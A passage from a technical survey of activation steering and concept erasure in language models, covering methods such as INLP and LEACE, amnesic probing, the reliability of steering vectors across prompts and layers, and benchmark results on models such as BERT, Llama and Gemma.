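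Straight steering is easiest to justify when only the endpoint matters. The straight and curved paths from Monday to Thursday end at the same average state, so someone who wants "Thursday" can steer straight to it. The curve matters when the target lies between the two endpoints, or when a fixed vector moves some prompts only part of the way.

Many of the concepts that people want to steer don't need intermediate values. For example, a model that either refuses a request or answers it has no state in between, as Tuesday is between Monday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues chose tasks where the concept's values have a known order and the answer is one of those values. They measured only the next token, and they list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested. Their weekday results are therefore not enough to assume that honesty also lies along a curve.

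A fitted curve also has an unfair advantage over a single vector. For ages, the curve passes through 91 averages, while the straight path uses only two. A fairer comparison would use a chain of straight steps through the same averages. A straight step between neighbouring days departs from the circle by at most 10% of its radius, so such a chain might achieve most of the benefit without a spline. Each step would still need a different vector, so if the chain worked, it would support linear steering over short distances but not the idea that one direction represents the whole concept.

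For an ordered concept, an experimenter can test whether a straight line is adequate before fitting a curve. The average hidden state for an intermediate value should lie close to the straight line between the two ends, and running the model from the nearest point on that line should produce the intermediate value. If both hold, a curve would improve little on the line.

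## What removing a direction does to the output

The fifth premise is that removing a direction that carries a concept should stop the concept from influencing the output. Researchers rely on this premise to test whether a model uses a concept and to stop the model from using it. If a concept spans several dimensions, as the weekdays do, the edit has to remove all of them. But even for a yes-or-no concept, the standard methods only guarantee limits on what a linear probe can read at one layer.

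### Removing one probe after another

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, starts from a trained probe. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe it as a loop:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights w to detect the concept.
2. Remove the part of every hidden state that lies along w. This projects the states onto the nullspace of w, the set of states whose dot product with w is zero.
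3. Train a new classifier on the projected states and project again.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest class.

INLP usually needs many rounds because a probe's weights can point well away from the mean difference. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the class averages differed by (3, 1) and the best probe pointed along (0.33, 4). Projecting out that direction leaves a difference of (2.90, −0.24) between the averages. A new probe then ranks a random positive example above a random negative one 75% of the time, down from 94%. A second round removes this remaining signal, along with everything else in the two coordinates.

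On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds of projection cut a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words from 100% to 49.3%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between the two groups' means protects against linear classifiers about as well as those 35 rounds. The single projection also leaves the similarities between words closer to their original values.

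### Removing the mean difference

LEACE removes the mean difference in a single step. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula given in the first section reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)] Δμ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ / (Δμ·Σ⁻¹Δμ),

where μ is the average of all the states, Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance of all the states together. Here w points the same way as the Fisher discriminant, the best linear probe in the earlier example. LEACE therefore uses a probe to measure how much of the concept a state contains, then subtracts that much of the mean difference.

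In the example, with equally common classes, w is about (0.067, 0.8). A state 3 units from the average along the noisy first coordinate scores 0.2, so LEACE subtracts (0.6, 0.2). Projecting out Δμ in the ordinary way subtracts (2.7, 0.9), because it treats all movement along Δμ as part of the concept. Both edits make the class averages equal, but the average squared change is 4.5 for LEACE and 10.6 for the ordinary projection.

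*LEACE* proves that no other affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) equalises the averages with a smaller mean squared change. The proof holds for every inner product, so replacing ordinary length with a fixed approximation to KL divergence, such as a pullback metric averaged over prompts, would produce the same eraser. In steering, by contrast, the best direction depends on the metric. The proof doesn't cover metrics that vary from state to state, such as the exact pullback metric.

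*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that the ordinary projection matches LEACE when the hidden states average zero and vary equally in all directions. Real hidden states rarely meet these conditions, and the ordinary projection then also deletes any component along Δμ that both classes share. The paper also shows that doubling the amount LEACE subtracts reverses the concept instead of erasing it. In the example, this moves the average positive state to the average negative one. The reversal assumes that every state belongs to one of the two classes.

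### A concept that survives erasure

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier of the erased concept at the edited layer can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, but this guarantee does not extend to the output distribution.

Suppose four equally common states sit at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the concept is present when the product of the coordinates is positive. The first two states have the concept and the other two lack it, but both pairs average (0, 0). The difference in means is zero, so LEACE leaves every state unchanged.

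After linear erasure, a later layer can still recover the concept with two neurons, one computing max(0, x + y) and the other max(0, −x − y). Their sum is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. If the layer subtracts 1 and writes the result to a third coordinate, that coordinate becomes 1 or −1. In a two-word vocabulary where the unembedding vectors of "yes" and "no" differ by 3 along this coordinate, the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% when the concept is present and 5% when it is absent.

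Removing a concept's direction at the last layer doesn't fully keep the concept out of the output, because softmax is nonlinear. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use the same four-quadrant arrangement with four output classes. If four words have the unembedding vectors (3, 3), (−3, −3), (3, −3) and (−3, 3), the state in each quadrant gives the matching word a probability of 99.5%, and the chosen word reveals the concept. They also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a two-way classifier can't leak the concept this way.

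They then removed gender from the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer that predicts a word from the text on both sides, and searched for classifiers that leaked as much gender information as possible. Classifiers with four to eight labels recovered almost all of it. Because they were looking for classifiers that leak, this result doesn't show that an ordinary vocabulary leaks as much. Still, a language model has far more than eight possible tokens, and its later layers are more flexible than a single softmax. On the GloVe vectors, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after the 35 rounds of INLP.

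The guarantee is also weaker for linear classifiers than it sounds:

- It covers loss, not accuracy or ranking. In the four-state example, answering "present" only when x + y exceeds 1 is right three times out of four. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC. If positive examples score 1, 1 and −2 and all negative ones score 0, the averages match, but a random positive outranks a random negative two times out of three.
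- It covers the whole dataset, not its subgroups. Among the states with x = 1, the value of y gives the concept away. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues make the same point about biographies, where gender may be unreadable across all professions but readable among nurses.
- It covers the data that produced the averages. In *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 experiment on how pleasant Llama-2-7B-chat represents a situation to be, classifiers trained on the eraser's own examples fell to chance. Classifiers trained on separate examples did better than chance.

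When *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of biographies, a classifier already trained to predict profession correctly classified men and women in the same profession at more similar rates. The typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the classifier was retrained on the edited representations.

Nonlinear erasers can remove more, but they have to discard more of the state. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions. *LEACE* conjectures that, unless we know in detail how the data arose, no edit can prevent every nonlinear function from recovering the concept without destroying other information. In the worst case, the states could contain the concept in effectively encrypted form.

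### How erasure changes predicted words

Researchers can test directly what a removed concept did by letting the model continue from the edited states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove linguistic properties from BERT's final hidden states and measured how well the model still predicted each word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The model could see the word it was predicting, so its accuracy before the edit was 94%.

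| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the commonest class | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
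| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find the start of a phrase fairly well, but removing it did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was about 0.09, though six points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical relations but only 22 to erase the end of a phrase, so part of the damage reflects how many dimensions it removed.

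The coarse part-of-speech result is more convincing because the control, removing random directions, did little harm. It produced a KL divergence of 0.36 from the original output, compared with 3.21 after erasure. The errors also fit the concept, with "and", "of" and "a" becoming "rotate", "say" and "final". When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from the model, erasure cut accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Knowing the part of speech helps more with determiners because there are only a few of them, compared with thousands of nouns.

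The choice of erasure method can change which layer a concept seems to matter most in. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11. When compared with random removal, Elazar and colleagues' INLP results had also pointed to layer 11 when the word was visible. INLP's peak at layer 6 may therefore have come mostly from the number of dimensions removed.

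The layer can also determine whether removing a direction hurts or helps the model's performance. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied LEACE to three concepts at each of BERT's 12 layers, with random erasures of matching size as a control. Erasing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy on an inference task from 59% to 45.7%. At some other layers, erasure improved performance, and averaged over the deep layers it helped slightly. The erasures passed 8 of 11 checks of whether they affected only their own concept. When the input was a pair of sentences, removing a single direction also noticeably changed the overall representation at 3 of the 12 layers.

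### Whether later layers rebuild the concept

Later layers can recover a concept that was erased at an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT and trained new probes on every later layer. When the word was visible, the probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy after removal in the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points after removal in deeper layers.

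For hidden words, however, the later probes reached only 33 to 42% after removal at layer 2, close to the 32% from always guessing the most common class. This is probably because a visible word's identity survives the edit, so a later layer can use it to recover that "cat" is a noun. When the word is hidden, the model has to infer the part of speech from the surrounding words, which the edit also affects. If so, a concept's return depends on whether the evidence for it survives, which the eraser doesn't control.

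Later layers can rebuild an erased concept, so *LEACE* erases it again at every layer, a procedure it calls concept scrubbing. It fits an eraser at the first layer, passes the edited states on, and fits a new eraser to the next layer's output. Erasers fitted in advance to the unedited model could miss what the later layers rebuild.

Removing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method that doesn't correct for correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

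The result for LEACE may be an overestimate too. In Pythia-6.9B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, but guessing from token frequencies alone gives 2.66. Two of the other three Pythia models also had losses above this level. A model that had only lost grammatical information should still do at least as well as one that ignores the context. Part of the damage probably comes from later layers receiving states unlike any they processed in training.

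Probes can also still detect a concept after it has lost its influence on the output. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) studied a soft filter that shrinks the directions associated with a concept without deleting them. Averaged over three models and seven targets, new probes were 89.3% accurate both before and after filtering. If the filter shrinks a coordinate to a hundredth of its size, a new probe can compensate by using a weight 100 times larger. The model's later layers have fixed weights and can't compensate, so the concept might hardly affect the output. LEACE and INLP made the concept harder for probes to detect, but the paper generated no responses after either edit, so it doesn't show whether they also changed the text more than the filter did.

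### From erasing to steering

Erasing a concept may be the wrong goal. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Representation Surgery* that a model without any representation of toxicity could produce more toxic text, because it can't tell toxic text from harmless text. Erasure moves toxic and harmless states to a common average, but someone who wants harmless text needs to move the toxic states to the harmless average and leave the harmless ones unchanged.

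They prove that the smallest affine edit that does this is

h′ = h + μ₀ − μ₁ for toxic states, and h′ = h for the rest,

where μ₁ is the toxic average and μ₀ the harmless one. This is the familiar mean-difference vector at full strength. Affine steering therefore gives a formal reason for using that vector, but only when a classifier first decides which states to edit. The proof doesn't cover adding the same vector to every state.

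A second version matches the covariances as well as the averages. With one coordinate, it becomes

h′ = μ₀ + (σ₀/σ₁)(h − μ₁),

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the two classes. This version can respond to some differences that LEACE misses. In the four-state example, x and y always agree when the concept is present and always disagree when it is absent, so the covariances differ although the averages don't. But a concept that depends on the sign of a product of three coordinates, xyz, can have equal averages and equal covariances, so neither version would change anything.

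Singh and colleagues tested both edits on the last hidden state of GPT-2 Large, using 10,000 harmless prompts. They edited a state only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one. Matching the averages lowered the measured probability of toxic output from 0.25 to 0.16, and also matching the covariances lowered it to 0.09. Both edits made the text less predictable to a larger model, raising perplexity from 24.7 to 28.0 with the first edit and 30.7 with the second. A competing method that requires extra training lowered the probability of toxic output to 0.02 at a perplexity of 27.2, a better trade-off between toxicity and fluency than the simpler affine edits gave.

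### What an ablation proves

Removing a direction to see what changes is called ablation. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines ideal erasure as changing the model's answer whenever it would have been the erased concept and leaving it the same otherwise. This standard is much closer to what a user wants than making the concept unreadable from the hidden state, but it is harder to meet.

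Adding a direction (steering) tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour in that setting, while removing it (ablation) tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the output depends on the larger of two coordinates, and both normally carry the concept. Increasing either one far enough strengthens the output, but removing one changes nothing because the other still carries the concept, so each is sufficient but not necessary. If the output instead requires both coordinates to be active, removing either one stops it, but adding one alone doesn't restore it.

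A direction can also seem necessary for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose every hidden state has a component of 5 along v, and this keeps an important neuron switched on. Projecting out v disables the neuron on every prompt, even though the component doesn't distinguish prompts that contain the concept from those that don't. LEACE would leave this component unchanged because it is the same in both classes. Removal and steering gave different results in Liu's medical-exam experiment, where projecting out the overthinking direction lowered accuracy, but no amount of steering along it reliably corrected the errors.

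*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* tested directions for classifying sentences, steering the model and removing a concept. The weights of a logistic-regression probe classified the sentences best, at about 83%, but steered poorly at later layers, and after they were removed a new classifier could detect the concept as well as before. The difference between "Love" and "Hate" could steer the model, but removing it didn't make the concept harder to detect either. Only the mean difference and a similar direction, computed from paired sentences without labels, did well at both steering and removal. The post measured removal by what a new classifier could detect, not by what the model wrote, so the test shows only whether a direction is necessary for that classifier, although the post treats it as a test of whether the direction is necessary for the model's understanding.

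Comparing an erasure with an equally large random edit helps separate the loss of a concept from general damage. Elazar and colleagues added a second check by giving BERT the erased labels back as extra inputs and retraining its output layer. For the coarse part of speech, word-prediction accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing labels were enough to account for the damage. This comparison overstates the recovery, because retraining raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without an erasure. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the 738 deleted dimensions also contained other information that the model needed.

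## Whether one vector works across prompts, layers and architectures

The sixth premise is that a steering vector keeps working on new prompts, at other layers and in other architectures. When a vector fails, a better one may exist for the same layer, or the same method may produce a working vector at another layer. Linearity is the problem only if no fixed vector works at any layer.

### Prompts on which steering backfires

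Much of the evidence on reuse comes from multiple-choice questions. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, both now well out of date. Most of the datasets cover a single behaviour, such as willingness to accept correction, and each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. The researchers computed the mean difference between the hidden states at the two answers, then added it to the hidden states on new questions at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the log-odds between the two answers as the strength varied. A positive slope means the vector pushes the model towards the behaviour.

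In every dataset the slope varied widely from question to question, which an average over all the questions does not show. In several datasets the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. Some datasets had two clusters of questions, and the vector pushed one of them the wrong way.

The labels on the answers explain part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomised which label (A or B, Yes or No) marked the answer showing the behaviour, so that the vector wouldn't simply represent a label. The models were still easier to steer towards one label than the other, and the favoured label differed between datasets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector adds 1 to the log-odds of the answer showing the behaviour and also adds 1.5 to the log-odds of "A" against "B". The total effect is 2.5 when "A" marks the behaviour and −0.5 when "B" does. If each label marks the behaviour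 on half of the questions, the average effect is 1, even though the vector steers the model away from the behaviour on half of them.

A vector added at the last layer can't pass this test, because it pushes towards the same letter on every question, the problem already raised for Liu's medical exam questions. The vector has to be added early enough for later layers to match the behaviour to a letter, and they may do this differently on each question. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and chose layer 13 of Llama and layer 21 of Qwen. The best layer hardly varied between datasets, so a poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the failures.

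They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and reused the vector from the plain prompts. Datasets that were easy to steer with the plain prompts mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Rank correlation only compares the order of the datasets, so it would still be 1 if every effect halved. The vectors generally worked less well on the altered prompts. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which is a problem because people usually steer to get behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

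### Predicting reliability from the training examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training examples that predict these failures. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 training and 500 test questions for each vector. At full strength, the vectors moved about a third of the test answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

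One predictor of how well steering works is how closely the individual training differences point in the same direction as their average, which is the steering vector. For each question, the researchers subtracted the hidden state for one answer from the hidden state for the other and took the cosine between that difference and the steering vector. Datasets with higher cosines had larger effects and fewer reversals.

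More data wouldn't raise the low agreement, because adding examples makes the average vector more stable without making the individual differences more alike. Suppose each difference consists of a shared part and a random part that is 1.5 times as long and at right angles to it. Each difference then has a cosine of only 0.55 with the shared direction, but two averages of 250 such differences have a cosine of about 0.99 with each other. Braun and colleagues found similar stability in practice, with cosines above 0.99 between vectors computed from 200 to 500 examples.

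The other predictor is how far apart the two classes lie along the steering vector, relative to their scatter. Datasets with better-separated classes were easier to steer. If the class averages are one standard deviation apart and both classes are normally distributed, 31% of each class falls on the wrong side of the midpoint, compared with 2% at four standard deviations. Researchers can calculate both predictors before steering, but the evidence for them so far comes from one old model and one type of question.

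Braun and colleagues extracted steering vectors with seven types of prompt, some of which included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. All seven types worked about equally well on average, even though vectors for the same behaviour had cosines with one another ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. The pullback metric allows for this, because two vectors can differ greatly along directions that hardly affect the output. This variation does make it hard to speak of a single direction for a behaviour.

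Braun's thesis, which covers the same experiments at greater length, concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple for behaviours that are often represented nonlinearly. The two predictors don't establish that. In the example above, agreement is poor even though the shared direction is perfectly straight. Agreement would also be lower if a dataset mixed several behaviours, a possibility that Tan and colleagues raise. Computing a separate vector for each group of similar questions is one way to tell these cases apart. If these vectors work where the overall average fails, the problem is using one vector for everything, and each group may still respond linearly.

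### Steering open-ended text

Most users want steering to change what a model writes, not its answers to multiple-choice questions. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning for open-ended writing. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its response. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

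| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning with few parameters (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

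The probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but steered less than half as well, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on the first premise.

ReFT-r1 trains a direction to detect the concept and to make the desired responses more likely when added to the hidden state. At test time, it and the mean difference both add a fixed direction at the same layer, but ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high, so much of the mean difference's poor result came from the vector itself. At layer 10 of the smaller model, ReFT-r1 scored 0.633, close to prompting's 0.698. Another vector trained on the output, but without the detection objective, scored only 0.026, so training on the output isn't enough by itself.

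On the larger model, prompting improved to about 1.07, while ReFT-r1 stayed at 0.630 at layer 20 and 0.401 at layer 31. It is unknown whether a better fixed vector could close this gap. The scores also may not carry over to traits such as honesty, because the concepts came from automatically generated labels for sparse autoencoder features, and many of those labels describe individual words.

### Side effects on other behaviours

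A vector that works on new prompts may still have unintended effects on other behaviours. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to reduce bias, reduce hallucination or comply with harmful requests. They then measured the steered models on all the other behaviours, including ten that they never steered. They scored success as the improvement divided by the room for improvement, so raising accuracy from 60% to 80% scores 0.5.

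Of the five methods compared, projecting out the mean difference was the most effective but had the largest side effects. A variant that also restores the average value for examples without the concept was less effective but had smaller side effects. Results depended heavily on the combination of method, model and behaviour. For example, steering against explicit bias worked better in Qwen, while steering against unsupported factual claims did almost nothing in Qwen and slightly more in Llama.

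Siu and colleagues found that steering had fairly small side effects on reasoning and TruthfulQA, which earlier work usually checked, but larger ones on social behaviours such as sycophancy and the model's tendency to describe itself as human. These larger effects appeared even though the researchers had already rejected any vector that changed the output too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by average KL divergence. They tested each social behaviour on only 110 prompts, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and small shifts may be noise.

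The best compromise was usually to steer conditionally, adding or removing the direction only when the hidden state resembles those of the target prompts. This often reduced side effects a lot with little loss of effectiveness. Like the affine edit that changes only toxic states, it relies on a detector to determine where to apply the vector, so the complete method is no longer linear even though the vector is still fixed.

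### Predicting which layer will work

Researchers often steer near the middle of a model or try every layer. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a cheaper way to choose, based on the logit lens, which decodes a hidden state as if no layers remained. The linear accessibility of a concept at that layer is

the share of prompts on which the correct next token y has the highest score u(y)·norm(h).

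If the right continent is the top token for 41 of 100 prompts about continents, the accessibility is 0.41. Calculating it takes no training or steering.

Billa built 25 small families of prompts, each with two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". For each family, Billa added the mean difference in activations between prompts with the two answers and recorded the rise in the target word's probability. In five models, from Pythia-2.8B to Llama-3.1-8B, the highest accessibility at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across the 23 or 24 usable families.

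Families with no accessibility and no steering effect account for much of that correlation in the smaller models. Among families with an accessibility above 0.1, it fell to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B. These figures come from 9 and 12 families, so the true correlation could be zero in either model. In the other three models, it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93. The correlation also depended on the families having the same format, and was only 0.18 across a more varied set with different numbers of possible answers. The measure therefore ranks similar tasks well, but it's much less clear that it could compare tasks as different as steering toward honesty and steering toward French.

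Billa also used accessibility to choose a layer for five broader tasks in Gemma-2-2B, excluding the last layer because the logit lens behaves oddly there. The table shows how much the target word's probability rises at the layer each rule selects.

| Task | Best of all 26 layers | Highest accessibility | Always the second-to-last layer | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, …") | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
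| Word changes ("The opposite of hot is") | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The layer chosen using accessibility was the best or very close to it in all five tasks. But a rule that ignores the concept and always steers at the second-to-last layer did almost as well, so these tasks barely test how well accessibility distinguishes between layers. Only four prompts for word changes and three for analogies had the target answer, so the vectors for those two tasks are noisy.

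### A middle layer where steering does nothing

Layer 13, in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, is the clearest example of a layer where steering has almost no effect. Accessibility there was zero for all five tasks. Adding the mean difference raised the target's probability by 0.006 for arithmetic and did not measurably raise it for the other four. Billa then tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris. The vector changed nothing at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

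The information already seemed to be present in the middle layers. Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct the hidden state before the unembedding. This produced the right word on more than half of the sequence prompts from layer 1 onwards, and on more than half of the geography and arithmetic prompts from layers 7 and 11 respectively. Billa states that accuracy exceeded 70% at layer 15 for all five tasks, but the paper's tables show that the best result at any layer was 65% for word changes and 63% for analogies.

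Billa concludes that the concept is present in a nonlinear form that a mean difference can't reach, but there are two reasons to doubt this. The correcting network reached 100% on geography, where Gemma answers only 60% of the questions correctly, so the network probably learned some of the answers instead of extracting them from the hidden state. Zero accessibility also doesn't imply nonlinearity. For example, a middle layer could represent a concept along its first coordinate, and a later layer could copy it to the second, the only one the unembedding uses. The concept would then be linear at the middle layer, and adding a vector along the first coordinate would change the output, but the logit lens wouldn't detect the concept there.

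Steering can work where this measure would probably be zero. Wu and colleagues' fixed vectors scored higher at layer 10 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B than at layer 20. Prompting scores for the two sets of concepts were similar, so easier concepts are unlikely to explain the difference. Wu and colleagues steered whole responses towards a topic and adjusted the strength for each concept, whereas Billa steered the next word, mostly with the mean difference at its original length. That step may have been too small to move the activations off a plateau, which is more of a risk when many layers remain. The middle-layer result therefore shows that Billa's method fails at that layer for these tasks, but does not show whether another vector would have succeeded there.

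### How a measure that skips the later layers can predict so well

The logit lens replaces the Jacobian J with the identity matrix, which the earlier results suggest is a poor approximation at a middle layer. According to Billa, the readout is roughly linear, so adding a vector d adds the logit lens reading of d to the scores, and steering works if that reading gives the target word a high score. The target word ranked third in the vocabulary for the continent vector but below 13,000th for the vector between "even" and "odd", where steering failed although the accessibility was 0.27.

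Steering worked mostly at the last few layers, where the approximation is reasonable. The approximation is bad at earlier layers, but this did no harm because the measure and the steering effect were both near zero there.

Direct alignment can't be the full explanation, because the target word's score in the reading of d predicted steering less well than accessibility did, even though accessibility doesn't use the steering vector. In the same three models, the correlations with steering were 0.73 to 0.84 for the score and 0.86 to 0.90 for accessibility.

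Some of the remaining correlation may come from measuring the effect as a change in probability. Adding 3 to a word's log-odds raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.02, but a probability of 0.2 to 0.83. When a model has narrowed the answer to a continent, it will probably give both "Europe" and "Asia" substantial probability, so accessibility is high and a modest push can switch the answer from one to the other. Repeating the analysis with log-odds would show how much of the correlation is due to this.

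The tuned lens predicts the final output better than the logit lens but was worse at choosing a layer for steering. The layers it selected gave 8% of the best available effect for analogies, 47% for sequences and slightly below zero for arithmetic, but it found the best layer for geography. Like a probe, it is trained, so it can decode an answer from correlated information before the answer lies along a direction that steering can use.

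Refusal has no single correct token, so for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct Billa replaced accessibility with the accuracy of separating harmful from harmless prompts. This accuracy correlated at 0.95 with the steering effect across eight layers. Braun and colleagues use a similar measure of separation, which may be the more practical guide for behaviours without a single correct token.

### Vectors trained for a single layer

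Training the vector on the task itself makes it easier to compare layers, because a weak result is less likely to come from how the vector was made. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one vector at one layer, rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems and keeping the model's weights fixed. They repeated this at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the vectors on six mathematics benchmarks.

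A single vector improved accuracy at most layers, and at many it recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. Several of these vectors matched a set trained at all layers together under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely token, but none did under ordinary random sampling. A fixed vector at one layer can therefore do a lot, but the gap under random sampling is some evidence that its effect is limited.

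Sinii and colleagues added a vector at one layer and recorded how it changed the hidden states at every later layer. The change soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers, so an early vector does not turn into the best later vector as it passes through the model. One layer on, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for all tokens, with cosines of at least 0.8 to the average change. In Qwen, this agreement declined with distance but stayed above 0.3.

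Two perpendicular steering vectors can have the same effect. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are interchangeable if a later layer uses only the sum of the two coordinates. Sinii and colleagues tested this by training new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither did as well. They conclude that different layers rely on different mechanisms. But at the end of Qwen's network, the average changes caused by the vectors from all the earlier layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another, so the vectors seem to produce a similar final state in different ways.

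The last layer's vector is the exception, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. It mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the unsteered model's accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and under greedy decoding, adding that word raised accuracy more than adding the vector did, possibly because the vector also disturbs every later token.

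A last-layer vector can improve mathematical reasoning without representing anything like "reason carefully". It changes the opening word, and the model continues from that word. The vector one layer earlier had a broader effect. It also favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", mainly through the last feed-forward network. Vectors with the same benchmark score can change the output in quite different ways, so it makes sense to inspect which tokens a vector promotes before naming it after a concept.

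### Other transformers, experts and recurrent models

Billa found a positive correlation between accessibility and steering across layers in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, ranging from 0.66 to 0.93 over three tasks. Gemma has an extra normalisation step, so the correlation holds across at least one difference in normalisation. In Qwen, the logit lens fails at the last layer because the final rescaling doesn't suit the states there. The tuned lens fixes this, raising accuracy on geography from 0.002 to 0.576, but it doesn't fix the problem in Gemma. Sinii and colleagues traced the weak results of their vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen to the rescaling at the start of layer 25. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of normalisation, since the models also differ in size and training data.

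In the models tested, how well steering works seems to depend more on the concept than on the model. Tan and colleagues found that mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in Llama and Qwen. Billa found that accessibility measured in Gemma predicted steering in Llama-3.1-8B about as well as accessibility measured in Llama itself, with a correlation of 0.88.

A mixture-of-experts model would be a harder test. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts, usually those with the highest scores for the current hidden state. Suppose expert A scores 1.0 and expert B scores 0.8, and each unit of a steering vector adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.5 to B's. At a strength of 0.5, the router switches from A to B, and the vector's effect can change abruptly. A Jacobian calculated below that strength describes only expert A. The steering results from Billa,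 Tan, Wu, Siu, Sinii and their colleagues all come from dense models, which use the same feed-forward network for every token, so they don't show how often such switches occur.

Billa measured accessibility in two models without standard attention, Mamba-1.4B (a state-space model) and RWKV-1.6B (a recurrent model), but left steering them to future work. In both, accessibility stayed at zero through most of the layers and rose sharply towards the end, as in the transformers. Peak accessibility closely matched the model's accuracy on most tasks, such as 0.77 and 77% for sequences in Mamba. This suggests that late layers in all three architectures write the answer in a form that the unembedding can use. It is weak evidence that steering would work, since even in transformers some accessible concepts were hard to steer.

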